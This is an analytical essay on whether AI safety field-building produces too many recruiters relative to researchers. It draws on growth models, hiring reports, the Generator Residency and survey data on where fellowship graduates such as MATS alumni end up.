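Two people a year is a plausible value for m. BlueDot's 100 careers over about five years come to roughly three a year for each of seven staff, or one a year for each of 20. But the field's growth alone can't determine f. By 80,000 Hours' count, the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, or about 54% a year. In the model, the whole field eventually grows at the continuous rate mf, so mf would be about 0.43. That fits m = 2 with f = 0.21, which gives nearly four researchers per recruiter. It fits m = 0.5 with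 f = 0.86 equally well, which gives six recruiters per researcher.

These equations are older than AI safety. In *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research*, Intriligator and Smith (1966) studied how to divide new scientists between teaching and research. A scientist who teaches does no research for now but produces more scientists. They looked for the split that maximized a society's welfare, counting both the years along the way and the state of science at the end.

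Lee and Leitmann (1997), in *On One Aspect of Science Policy Based on An Uncertain Model*, kept the equations but asked only how to reach a chosen number of teachers and researchers when nobody knows the exact rates. Their version includes people leaving, which the table above ignores. In one of their simulations, each teacher produces about 1.5 new scientists a year, and about 35% of teachers leave each year. To keep the number of teachers steady, 0.35 ÷ 1.5, or 23%, of new scientists have to become teachers. The equivalent for AI safety is the fraction of recruiters who leave each year, divided by m. Even a mature field therefore needs some of its newcomers to recruit, and it would eventually shrink if f were zero, as a critic might want.

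### When to stop making recruiters

The recruiter share can change over time. A field might want as many researchers as possible by a deadline, perhaps the arrival of AI systems so capable that safety research has to be ready by then. In the model, the best plan is for everyone who joins more than 1/m years before the deadline to become a recruiter, and for everyone who joins later to become a researcher.

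Suppose a newcomer joins with τ years left before the deadline. As a researcher, she adds one to the final count. As a recruiter who brings in m people a year, all of them researchers, she adds mτ. Recruiting is better when mτ is greater than 1, so when more than 1/m years remain. With m = 2, the field should switch from recruiting to research six months before the deadline.

Switching produces many more researchers than keeping a constant share. Starting from the same 10 recruiters, the plan produces 201 researchers in two years, compared with 67 for the best constant share, about 0.64. Over five years it produces about 81,000, compared with about 9,000 for the best constant share.

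Maximising the number of researchers on the last day is a strange goal, since research done earlier is useful too. Suppose the field instead wants the most researcher-years. A newcomer with τ years left can add τ years by doing research herself, or mτ²/2 years of other people's research by recruiting. These are equal when τ = 2/m, so the switch from recruiting to research should come twice as long before the deadline, which is one year before it when m = 2. A field whose later work builds on its earlier work should switch sooner still.

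Even a perfectly timed switch leaves many recruiters. Whatever the value of m, the field ends with one recruiter for every researcher under the first goal and one for every two researchers under the second. Before the switch there are no researchers. For years, therefore, the ratio of recruiters to researchers at any one time would not distinguish a well-run field from a failed one.

### Where the plan goes wrong

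The danger is that the switch never comes, or comes too late. With m = 2, a field that expects to have five years but gets only four and a half ends up with no researchers, because it had planned to start producing them at that point. A field that had split its newcomers evenly from the start would have 890. Since nobody knows how much time there is, it is worth having some researchers at every stage as insurance.

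The switch would matter less if recruiters could become researchers at the last minute. 80,000 Hours thinks that moving from direct work into field-building is generally easier than the reverse, partly because recruiting leaves people with fewer publications and less specialized knowledge. That gives someone who is unsure a reason to try research first. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested that her team promise a monthly stipend for five years to anyone who tried field-building, failed and could not find another decent job. The commenter expected that the team would rarely have to pay, because the people it most wanted would find work easily.

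A cap on research jobs removes most of the advantage of a high recruiter share. If there are only 500 jobs, the field in the table fills them after 9.4 years when f is 0.1, after 3.9 years when f is 0.5, and after 3.4 years when f is 0.9. By then it has 66, 510 or 4,510 recruiters, respectively. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 fills the jobs about six months sooner but takes 4,000 more recruiters. Once the jobs are filled, every new researcher has to wait for one. Recruiters could raise the cap by starting research organizations, but in the model they only recruit.

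Small losses of quality at each step of recruitment also compound. Suppose each newcomer does q times as much good research as their recruiter would have done. Replacing m with mq in the formulas then counts researchers by the work they do. With f = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the 9,002 researchers of year five do the work of about 1,490 people as good as the founders, because the typical recruiter is by then about nine steps from a founder. With q = 0.5, they do the work of 99, less than the 112 for a field with f = 0.5 and the same q.

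In the model, newcomers start work the day they arrive. If everyone needs d years of training first, the switch has to come 2d + 1/m years before the deadline, because a new recruiter must train before she finds researchers, who must then train too. With m = 2, that is two and a half years if training takes a year, and a year and a half if it takes six months. A field with two years left should therefore still be making recruiters if training takes six months, but should already have stopped if it takes a year.

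So the length of training matters a great deal to anyone who expects powerful AI soon. Bergal told a commenter that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of first getting involved, and that short timelines count mainly against work with high-school students. Another commenter expected AI to outdo top human experts around 2028 and guessed that half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research. This commenter would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting. A third replied that newcomers would use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge.

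**Recruits who help build more powerful AI.** The model also assumes that no one who is trained makes matters worse. A commenter used made-up figures to defend programmes that lose some people to capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 more to each, the ratio improves from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. Even with that better ratio, the field is worse off if the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer by more than the extra safety researchers can make up for. Someone at MATS estimated in the same discussion that a typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, but said the number might be 10. On either figure a programme could lose half its graduates and still do good, but the estimate is a personal guess.

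### If recruiting gets harder as the field grows

The model's least realistic assumption may be that recruiters keep finding two people a year forever. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) instead assumes that a movement grows until it levels off. On that assumption, one more recruit mostly makes the movement reach its final size a little sooner.

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten extra recruits put it one day ahead of schedule. Over the long run, this adds a day of work from each of the 90,000 members still to come, or about 250 years of one person's work. That is 25 years for each extra recruit. The figure falls to less than three years if the movement will stop at 20,000 members, and rises to more than 2,500 if it will reach 10 million. An argument for recruiting first can therefore depend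 almost entirely on a guess about how large the field will get.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that young movements should give growth a lot of weight and that mature ones should usually prefer direct work, which is roughly the switching rule. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's forum post wrote in 2022 that this line of thinking had shaped many community-building efforts, mostly for the better. But several of the paper's qualifications count against applying its conclusion to AI safety.

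The 25-year figure is based on the assumption that members cause most of the growth. Cotton-Barratt expected an extra recruit to matter much less when growth is driven by something outside the movement, such as the spread of a new technology. 80,000 Hours credits part of AI safety's growth to the rise of large language models, which would have drawn attention to the subject even without student groups.

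Cotton-Barratt also treated efforts to prevent human extinction as an exception. Charities that fight poverty already had programmes that worked, so a lack of direct work was not limiting their growth. Work on extinction risks had few credible projects to show people, so doing more direct work was among the best ways to attract them. In the model, m depends on S, because a field with no researchers has little to recruit people into. The field has far more research to show now than it did in 2015, but the argument is still a problem for anyone who would have started with recruiters alone.

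Careless recruiting can lose a movement more people than it gains. In another of the paper's examples, a movement of 10,000 is on course to reach a million members when a controversial campaign brings in 300 people at once but puts off 1% of potential members. The campaign looks like a success at first, but the movement eventually loses 10,000 members it would otherwise have had. In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added that large groups are harder to coordinate and that people differ in how much they can contribute, so the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

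*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) includes money as well as people. The movement can use both for direct work or recruiting, and it can invest money for later. Under the paper's assumptions, the best plan leads to a movement of constant size, with constant shares of members recruiting and doing direct work. Spending on each activity keeps growing, but at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. If it goes to recruiting, Sempere and Trammell call the result "Ponzi-esque". That term describes the budget more than the people, since recruiting is meant to increase the number of members who do direct work.

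The movement stops growing because members leave at a steady rate while recruits become harder to find. In a simple version, a movement of L people gains 5√L recruits a year and loses 5% of its members. At 2,500 people it gains 250 and loses 125, so it grows. At 10,000 it gains 500 and loses 500, so it stops growing. Sempere noted that the result would change if every recruiter could always bring in another person each year, which the model with R and S assumes.

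An earlier draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere 2021), reached a different conclusion about how to allocate people. Nearly all the members who are not earning money end up recruiting, or nearly all end up in direct work, unless the parameters balance exactly. In the simplest case, they end up in direct work if the movement would shrink without deliberate recruiting, and according to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected it would. The draft also gives some support to recruiting first, because a movement too poor to follow the ideal plan should begin by spending nearly all its money on growth. But AI safety has a few very rich donors, so it is not obviously that poor.

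Both versions are about patient movements, and AI safety may not be one. Sempere and Trammell count a movement as patient if δ < r − γη, where δ is its yearly discount rate, including the chance of a catastrophe, and r is the return on its investments. The growth of labour productivity is γ, and η measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. If r is 6%, γ is 3% and η is 1, δ has to be below 3% a year. Someone who expects the decisive period for AI to come in about five years has a δ nearer 20%.

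In the model, the movement also cannot change the risk of catastrophe, although the purpose of AI safety is to reduce it. The model also leaves out research that makes later work easier. Such research would give a young field a reason to start some research early, even while recruiting remains its main activity.

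## The view that there are too few recruiters and organizers

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that AI safety produces too few recruiters, whereas critics say it turns too many newcomers into recruiters. They thought the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, meaning people in non-research jobs such as programme management, operations, recruiting or founding organizations. They estimated that a few hundred people did such work, compared with a few thousand researchers.

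If that is roughly right, recruiters are a small minority of the people employed in AI safety, and the simplest version of the pyramid charge is wrong. But the estimate probably leaves out students, and Kairos alone supports more than 100 student organizers each semester. Many generalists, such as the finance director of a research institute, don't recruit anyone, so the field could be short of generalists and still have too many recruiters.

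### Fellowships and vacancies

Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships, including MATS and SPAR, to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other programmes to train around 300. They based the larger estimate partly on private information and on trends up to late 2024. That estimate includes part-time programmes, and someone who did SPAR in spring and MATS in summer would presumably count twice.

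Few of the 300 were training to be recruiters. Two of the seven programmes support entrepreneurs, two prepare people for policy jobs in the United States and the European Union, one trains journalists and one trains people to communicate about AI. The seventh is Pathfinder, the programme for student organizers, and most of its fellows still plan to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and a few places on Constellation's Astra Fellowship lead to only 5 to 10 field-building hires a year. If the field had 200 professional recruiters and a tenth of them left each year, it would need 20 replacements a year to keep the same number.

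Kairos and Constellation's other evidence came from hiring. Research openings at the organizations they knew attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research openings often drew hundreds of applications, but only zero to five came from people who met the core requirements: commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They relied on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior people, and did not name the employers. They looked mainly at jobs that require more knowledge of the field than a BlueDot course provides, and accepted that an organization can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field.

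80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* similarly reports that fast-growing organizations often struggle to find chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. Its *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says operations and management are neglected because people find it less exciting to help others work on a problem than to work on it themselves.

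Research jobs are still much more common. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses three years of AI safety advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 43% asked for research skills, 24% for policy skills and 15–19% for operations skills, depending on how one counts operations. An advertisement could ask for several. These figures don't contradict Kairos and Constellation, since a job can be both rare and hard to fill. In the same analysis, employers filling leadership jobs most often wanted management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and cared little about research skills.

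### Why so few people train for these jobs

Suppose Ruth finds during her SPAR project that she is better at running things than at research. She has no obvious next step as an organizer, whereas a researcher would know which programme to apply to next, and a place at MATS would help employers judge them. Employers don't want to give an important job to someone untested, and Ruth has few places to prove herself. A few years ago she might have started her own project, but Kairos and Constellation think this has become harder now that established organizations and networks already do much of the work.

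One reader of a similar argument suggested that employers rarely take on trainees in operations because bad operations work can harm the whole organization, whereas bad research by a beginner mostly wastes a mentor's time. If so, a training programme has to find tasks that matter enough to teach beginners something but that they can safely get wrong.

A graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who have not yet started university, argued against research-centred training in 2025, after six months of failed fellowship applications. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, and those who get in are more likely to stay in the field. Organizations later choose managers and advocates from among them. The graduate concluded that many of these managers and advocates are using their second-best skill, while someone who narrowly missed a research place but would have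 been excellent at advocacy has gone elsewhere.

A fellowship that selects for research ability could turn away most of the best organizers. If research and organizing ability were unrelated, a fellowship that admitted the best 5% of researchers would admit only 5% of the best organizers. The loss would be smaller the more strongly the two abilities are correlated, but nobody seems to have measured that correlation.

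The Non-Trivial graduate imagined two candidates for a senior management job: a MATS alumnus who had risen to research manager, and an experienced technology manager with an MBA. The graduate complained that employers would favour the MATS alumnus. Someone who had done a lot of hiring in the field replied that employers would be right to do so. This person had taught technical people to manage adequately, but could not teach someone like the technology manager enough to set research priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organization and seen all of them drop out.

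These replies are convincing about people who manage researchers, but less so about people who organize conferences. Some critics want recruiters to do research first, while Kairos and Constellation want a route into organizing that doesn't require it. That route would produce more recruiters without research experience, which is what those critics want to prevent.

### Founders

Kidd, the director of MATS, makes a related argument in *AI safety undervalues founders*. People who worry about catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, while founding an organization suits the opposite temperament. Research also brings more status and often more money than founding. Kidd says that even the field's successful founders mostly hold research-heavy jobs. As a founder and field-builder, Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest.

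Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS grow 120% a year and applications from would-be fellows 80% (both figures are from a later version of the essay), while the number of working researchers grows only 25%. Kidd wants the field to grow between 10-fold and 100-fold in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold (1.25⁸ ≈ 5.96). Tenfold growth would take 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%.

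Kidd concludes that the main constraints are shortages of founders and training programmes. But if applications are growing so much faster than the workforce, the field is already good at attracting people, and its difficulty comes after they apply. Kidd calls for more founders of every kind, but the case is much stronger for those who start research organizations, which create jobs for these applicants, than for those who start introductory courses, which mostly create more applicants.

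Critics of the essay replied that founders in this field get poor feedback. A company whose product is bad loses customers, but an AI safety nonprofit can survive as long as funders and fashionable people in the San Francisco Bay Area approve of it. Hoffman makes a similar complaint about organizations that depend on trust. One commenter had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, hoping for a multiplier effect. The participant whose mind the commenter most obviously changed left an unrelated job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

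### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, to start fixing the shortage. In summer 2026 they brought 27 residents to Berkeley, paid them $6,000 a month and covered their housing and travel. Residents spent the first weeks pitching projects and meeting people in the field, then carried out the projects with a mentor and a budget.

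Kairos and Constellation have described what 25 of the 27 residents worked on. At least 15 of them mainly worked on attracting, training or placing people. Two ran a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. One organized a weekend to interest 40 leading debaters in the subject, one built a shared database of job candidates, and another planned a scheme to place full-time organizers with student groups. Five more residents did some recruiting or training alongside other work. One of these five, a chief of staff, spent the largest part of the summer hiring for a new organization. Among the rest, one built tools for research on the welfare of AI models and another assisted a senior member of Constellation's staff.

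By this count, 60% of the described residents worked mainly as recruiters. The three-month format may explain part of that, since a resident can plan and run a workshop in that time but can't serve as a research institute's chief operating officer and then leave. Even so, a programme that began with a general shortage of organizers and managers has so far put most of its effort into recruiting.

It is too early to know whether the residency worked. The organizers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within 12 months, by August 2027. When Kairos advertised for someone to run the next residency, it called the first cohort successful but gave no placement figures. One resident was recruiting for METR, which evaluates AI models, and others worked as chiefs of staff, but these were summer projects and may not have become permanent jobs.

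Other programmes have followed. SPAR has added projects for generalists, some with mentors from Generator, and MATS has added a Founding & Field-Building track. Gen Stream runs a one-week programme in London for generalists at an earlier stage than Generator's. In *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, people from the residency advise university students to get heavily involved in their AI safety group, or to start one, and give the multiplier argument as the reason.

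An organizer can now progress from a student group to Gen Stream or SPAR, then to Generator, and then perhaps to a job at Kairos. Kairos and Constellation wanted organizers to have this kind of career path. A sceptic would add that a person could follow it to the end while only helping others enter its early stages. That would be harmless if many of those others left for research or policy, but otherwise a serious problem.

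### Which vacancies are for recruiters

The jobs that employers describe as hard to fill differ a good deal in how much recruiting they involve.

| Job | Is it a recruiting job? |
|---|---|
| Organizer of student groups, courses or fellowships | Yes |
| Recruiting lead at a research organization | Yes, but each hire fills an existing job |
| Programme manager | Yes on a training programme, no on a research project |
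| Chief operating officer, chief of staff or operations manager | No, they support whatever the organization does |
| Communications specialist | Usually not, unless the aim is to attract newcomers |
| Grantmaker | No, although some of the grants pay recruiters |
| Founder | Depends on the organization |

A research institute's trouble finding an operations manager is weak evidence that the field needs more student organizers. Its researchers may be handling visas and leases themselves, and filling the job would free up that time without adding any recruiters. Much of the evidence from 80,000 Hours is about jobs of this kind.

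Kairos' own vacancies, by contrast, are mostly recruiting jobs, and none is a support job at a research organization. Later in 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work and listed ten openings. Seven are recruiting jobs by the definition used here: the head of Generator, two people to support student groups, two to run workshops, a head of talent operations to place people in jobs, and a research manager for SPAR. The eighth is running an incubator for new organizations. The last two are on a special projects team that might do anything from organizing events to making grants.

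Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 by the time of the announcement, and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year. It added nine people in less than a year, about as many as Kairos and Constellation estimated that Pathfinder and Astra supplied to the whole field. Employers must be finding field-builders in other ways, so their estimate of 5 to 10 understates the supply.

This growth also makes a reported shortage harder to interpret. When recruiting organizations expand, they advertise for recruiters, and if few good candidates apply, they report that recruiters are scarce. Hospitals are short of nurses for a similar reason, and few people conclude that there are too many hospitals, but a hospital's patients are independent evidence that it needs the nurses. For a recruiting organization, the equivalent evidence would be employers who need its graduates and can't find them elsewhere.

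Kairos and Constellation had an interest in the conclusion because they run recruiting programmes. Their April argument was also an advertisement for the residency, which had a deadline later that month. But they know more than most people about who applies for these jobs. They said that generalists were harder to find than researchers, and were careful not to claim that generalists did more good.

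### Whether hundreds of rejections show a shortage

If 300 people apply for a job and three qualify, good candidates may be scarce or the employer may be asking for too much. Two people who were trying to enter the field as generalists looked into this. They first collected the views of a few people who ran or hired for AI safety organizations, mostly in field-building and governance.

Personal connections were the most reliable way into the field. One person who matched candidates with jobs said that about half the roles were related to operations. The leader of a small research organization no longer had any trouble hiring. Employers disagreed about whether to prioritize commitment to the mission or professional skill, so the same candidate could look excellent to one and hopeless to another.

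Several interviewees thought that a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. A reader who had run a regional AI safety group doubted this, because people in the field see the problem so differently that a short summary of each view gives only an illusion of understanding. The shortage is real if newcomers need years to learn enough, but if they need only weeks, employers are turning away people they could train between the offer and the first big decision.

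The pair then did 25 more interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one organization reports 670 applications for a single special projects job. A hiring manager describes regularly finding at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of zero to five. The difference may be partly because the employers counted candidates at different stages. Another organization found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

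Some employers would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Whether such caution makes sense depends on how much damage a bad hire does. Take some invented numbers:

- Waiting for a safe candidate leaves the job empty for eight months.
- A bad hire leaves after three months, and the eight-month search then starts again.
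- A good hire adds V of value a month, and a bad one does C of harm a month.

Hiring a promising candidate now gains 8V if she is good. If she is bad, it loses 3C in harm and another 3V because the right person arrives three months later. With a probability p that she is good, the employer should hire her when

8pV > (1 − p)(3C + 3V).

If a bad hire does as much harm as a good one does good, p needs to be above 43%, rising to 69% if a bad hire does five times as much harm. An organization can therefore have a good reason to reject someone who would probably have done well, especially for a job with access to money or confidential information. The same standard is harder to defend for a junior events organizer.

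To applicants, this does not feel like a shortage. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the web designer Emily Marais describes six months of treating paid work as a side project while volunteering for two AI safety organizations. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. A commenter argued that nobody would have to work unpaid for months if demand were huge, and that people should instead say the field lacks highly skilled generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how to put that in a job advertisement, since "senior" would discourage talented young people and relying on referrals would mean never hiring outside West's circle.

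In a reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, the manager of the 80,000 Hours job board gives two reasons for the mismatch. Applicants with excellent credentials often lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and an organization may need more people but not have enough managers to take them on.

Employers also seem to want more experience than most trainees have. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings, research jobs included, at eight organizations on one day in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The interviewers heard much the same about generalists, that experienced people were scarce even if there might be no shortage of keen juniors. Research has a similar shortage of senior staff. A three-month residency can help a talented beginner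 get started, but it can't give her ten years of experience running a department.

Recruiters might therefore do more good by finding experienced professionals than by attracting more students, who are coming anyway. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many applicants cited recent events in AI as the reason for their interest. The number of strong applicants rose more slowly than the total, so Kairos needs people who can sort and place candidates more than it needs people who can attract them.

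Kairos and Constellation also thought that each additional researcher was contributing less, especially outside the most talented tenth, and that AI might automate research before most other kinds of work. This weakens the usual case for recruiting, because if an extra researcher matters less, so does a recruiter who mainly produces researchers. They can reply that the field now needs people to turn its ideas into policy and to spend its money well. But that is a reason to recruit policy staff, managers and grantmakers, and most of their first residents were working on recruitment itself.

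## Where graduates go, and how many recruiters there are per researcher

If AI safety recruiting mostly produced more recruiters, most graduates of the field's programmes would work for organizations that run programmes, and the field would have at least as many recruiters as researchers. Programmes have published a fair amount about their graduates, and one person has tried to count the field's staff, organization by organization. These data have serious faults, but they rule out the strongest version of the criticism.

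### What programmes report about their graduates

While advertising its ninth cohort in 2025, MATS said that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and found about the same retention rate.

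Clay treats the 80% figure as rough. It rests on quick judgements, made partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of an AI safety job. The sample includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who Clay estimates are a third to a half of all alumni, and some were still in a fellowship at the time. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring and training, Weronika Żurek thinks the true figure for such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote ones.

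Several of the figures below come from *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no ties to them.

| Programme | Reported outcome | Who the figure covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 80% in AI safety or security | Alumni from before 2025 | Advertisement for fellows, 2025 |
| MATS, first four programmes | 78% in alignment work | 72 people, 46% of those eligible | Alumni survey, 2024 |
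| Nine fellowships, including MATS | About 80% in AI safety | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Clay |
| LASR Labs, a research programme | 90% in AI safety or security | Not stated | Recruitment posts |
| Talos, a European policy fellowship | 70% | 58 of 83 alumni | Donation appeal |
| BlueDot | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not stated | BlueDot's own publicity |
| Kairos, including SPAR and Pathfinder | About 80 people in full-time jobs | All past participants | Funding announcement, 2026 |

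To get its figure, Kairos had an AI agent search for everyone who had taken part in its programmes, then checked the matches by hand. It counted only full-time jobs at organizations it considered central to the field, and calls the result conservative. Kairos trained more than 600 people in its first year alone, so the 80 people it counted are at most about 13% of its participants. That is far below MATS's 80%, but many people in SPAR and Pathfinder are still at university, while MATS mostly takes people who are nearly ready for a job.

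BlueDot's 25% is hard to interpret because Thomas-Walters could find no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. An older evaluation of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course is more useful. Of 342 participants, 105 started working on AI safety afterwards, but the evaluation credited the course with only about 20 of them. The rest were already interested in such a career, and the course helped them start sooner. At £440 a student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of the 20. Those 20 are 19% of the new entrants, roughly twice the share that 80,000 Hours assumed when it estimated BlueDot's effect.

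ARENA and AI Safety Camp are missing from the table. ARENA publishes reports and sets out their limitations, and Thomas-Walters found its figures more modest than most. AI Safety Camp, a research programme that began in 2018 and runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd, the director of MATS, suspected that it did so because its fundraising had gone badly, whereas programmes with secure funding had little reason to.

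In Clay's profiles, thirteen people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. The true numbers are probably higher, since people tend to leave less competitive programmes off their LinkedIn profiles.

In Clay's data, 11% of graduates of the later fellowships went on to another fellowship. The rate was 7% for MATS fellows and 20% for fellows from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. Clay found this surprising and not very efficient. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is a period of paid, supervised career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Either way, most fellows do not keep moving from one training programme to another.

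The figures in the table don't separate research jobs from recruiting jobs, so they could all be correct even if half of these graduates were recruiters. A graduate who runs experiments at Redwood Research and one who supports student groups at Kairos both count as successes. Clay also found that most alumni in AI safety worked for nonprofits, but that doesn't distinguish researchers from recruiters, because Redwood and Kairos are both nonprofits.

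### How many of them do research

The closest thing to a breakdown by type of work is a 2024 MATS survey of people from its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control (limiting the harm an AI system could do even if its goals were bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was working on capabilities, as were two others who replied after MATS had calculated its statistics.

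That leaves 21%, or about 15 people, and any recruiters are probably among them. But one of the 15 had a postdoctoral job on an unrelated subject and another was working on AI policy in the US government, so recruiters probably made up well below 21% of respondents. The main doubt is that someone employed by a training programme could have described that job as working on alignment.

Non-response is a bigger problem. The response rate implies that MATS had about 157 alumni from those programmes, and 56 of them reported doing alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share is more likely to be below the 78% among respondents than above it.

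Independent research can also be a stopgap. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* follows a group who stayed on for extra months of research. Not all of them went into recruiting. By December 2024, within five months of finishing, 33% were independent researchers, 22% were doing PhDs, 17% had no job and only 6% worked at technical safety organizations. These percentages would fit a group of 18, in which case 6% is one person.

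A larger MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, but it grouped them by type of employer (AI safety organizations, leading AI companies, government and academia). A recruiter at a safety nonprofit would again be counted with the researchers. MATS (2026) warns that the people who answered were unusually engaged and successful. Its published figures are also inconsistent, with 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organizations in the table but "50–80%+" in the accompanying summary.

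Neither survey suggests that many fellows become recruiters. Kairos and Constellation, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, say from experience that research fellows rarely move into non-research jobs of any kind, and that the fellowships are better at turning undecided people into researchers than the reverse. This claim helps their argument that there are too few organizers, but it also agrees with the MATS survey.

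Someone at MATS, drawing on its longer-term career records, has given a different ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Anyone who thinks AI companies are making the problem worse would find this result of recruiting more worrying than extra recruiters.

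### Student organizers

The pyramid criticism is more plausible for student groups, because everyone who runs one is a recruiter. In autumn 2025, Pathfinder supported 65 organizers at 51 universities, according to Kairos, and it now supports more than 100 each semester. If all these organizers stayed in recruiting, they would soon outnumber the staff of every training programme.

Like Pathfinder's fellows, university organizers usually want to become researchers, according to Żurek, who gives two reasons: most study computer science or something close to it, and technical jobs usually pay better. Żurek came to AI safety by organizing an effective altruism community and found the move to professional field-building long and difficult, even with the help of a six-month fellowship.

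Organizers' plans are weaker evidence than their later careers, but nobody has published data on those careers. Kairos and Constellation give a figure of 5 to 10 field-building hires a year from Pathfinder and Astra's field-building places combined, which allows a rough estimate. If about 100 different people pass through Pathfinder in a year, at most 5–10% of them become professional recruiters by this route. If 165 people do, the range is at most 3–6%. Some organizers must also get such jobs in other ways, so the real share could be higher.

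Organizers who move into direct work may now do so quickly. Kairos used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates 5 to 9 months. For Pathfinder, "most promising" means roughly the top 30% of fellows. Kairos gives no figures for the rest and doesn't say how many of the top group went into research.

These estimates leave out students who help with a group for a year and then leave AI safety. These students spent their time recruiting and produced no research, which is what critics complain about. A programme could measure how common this is by tracing all its former organizers, including those in unrelated jobs.

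### Nine careers

Bergal's post for Coefficient Giving includes the stories of nine people, and their present work is easy to sort.

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Research | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Adam Kaufman (Redwood Research), Gabriel Wu (OpenAI) |
| Grantmaking | Max Nadeau and Catherine Brewer (both Coefficient Giving) |
| Field-building | Ryan Kidd (MATS), Rachel Weinberg (founder of The Curve, a conference on AI) |
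| Communications | Aric Floyd (video host for AI in Context) |

At most two of the nine are recruiters, and Weinberg is a doubtful case, because The Curve mainly brings together people who already have strong and opposing views about AI. But Bergal admits partly cherry-picking the nine for work that was already visibly useful. That favours researchers and founders over people who run reading groups, so two in nine should not be taken as an estimate of the recruiter share.

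The stories are better evidence about how long people spend recruiting. At least five of the nine helped to build groups or programmes early on:

- Wu directed Harvard's AI safety group.
- Brewer helped to run Oxford's effective altruism group.
- Floyd did several short stints of community-building, including one at MIT.
- Weinberg started a group at her university.
- Kidd co-organized one in Queensland.

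Wu, Brewer and Floyd have since moved on to other work. A survey taken while all five were organizing would have found five recruiters, and a later one at most two. Critics who judge the field by its student groups are therefore likely to overestimate how many people make a career of recruiting.

Recruiting can add researchers indirectly when a graduate starts an organization. While at MATS, Hobbhahn developed a research agenda and found the first members of the team that became Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS. If that is right, the work of a few recruiters led to a whole team of researchers, although very few fellowships can expect a graduate like that.

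### Whether graduates would have got there anyway

Graduates' jobs are good evidence of where people go after a programme, but only weakly suggest that the programme sent them there. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people that keen might well have entered the field anyway, in which case the programme could be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as its effect on them.

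None of the 17 audited programmes had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and was not in the audit, published its own impact assessment in response and promised to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

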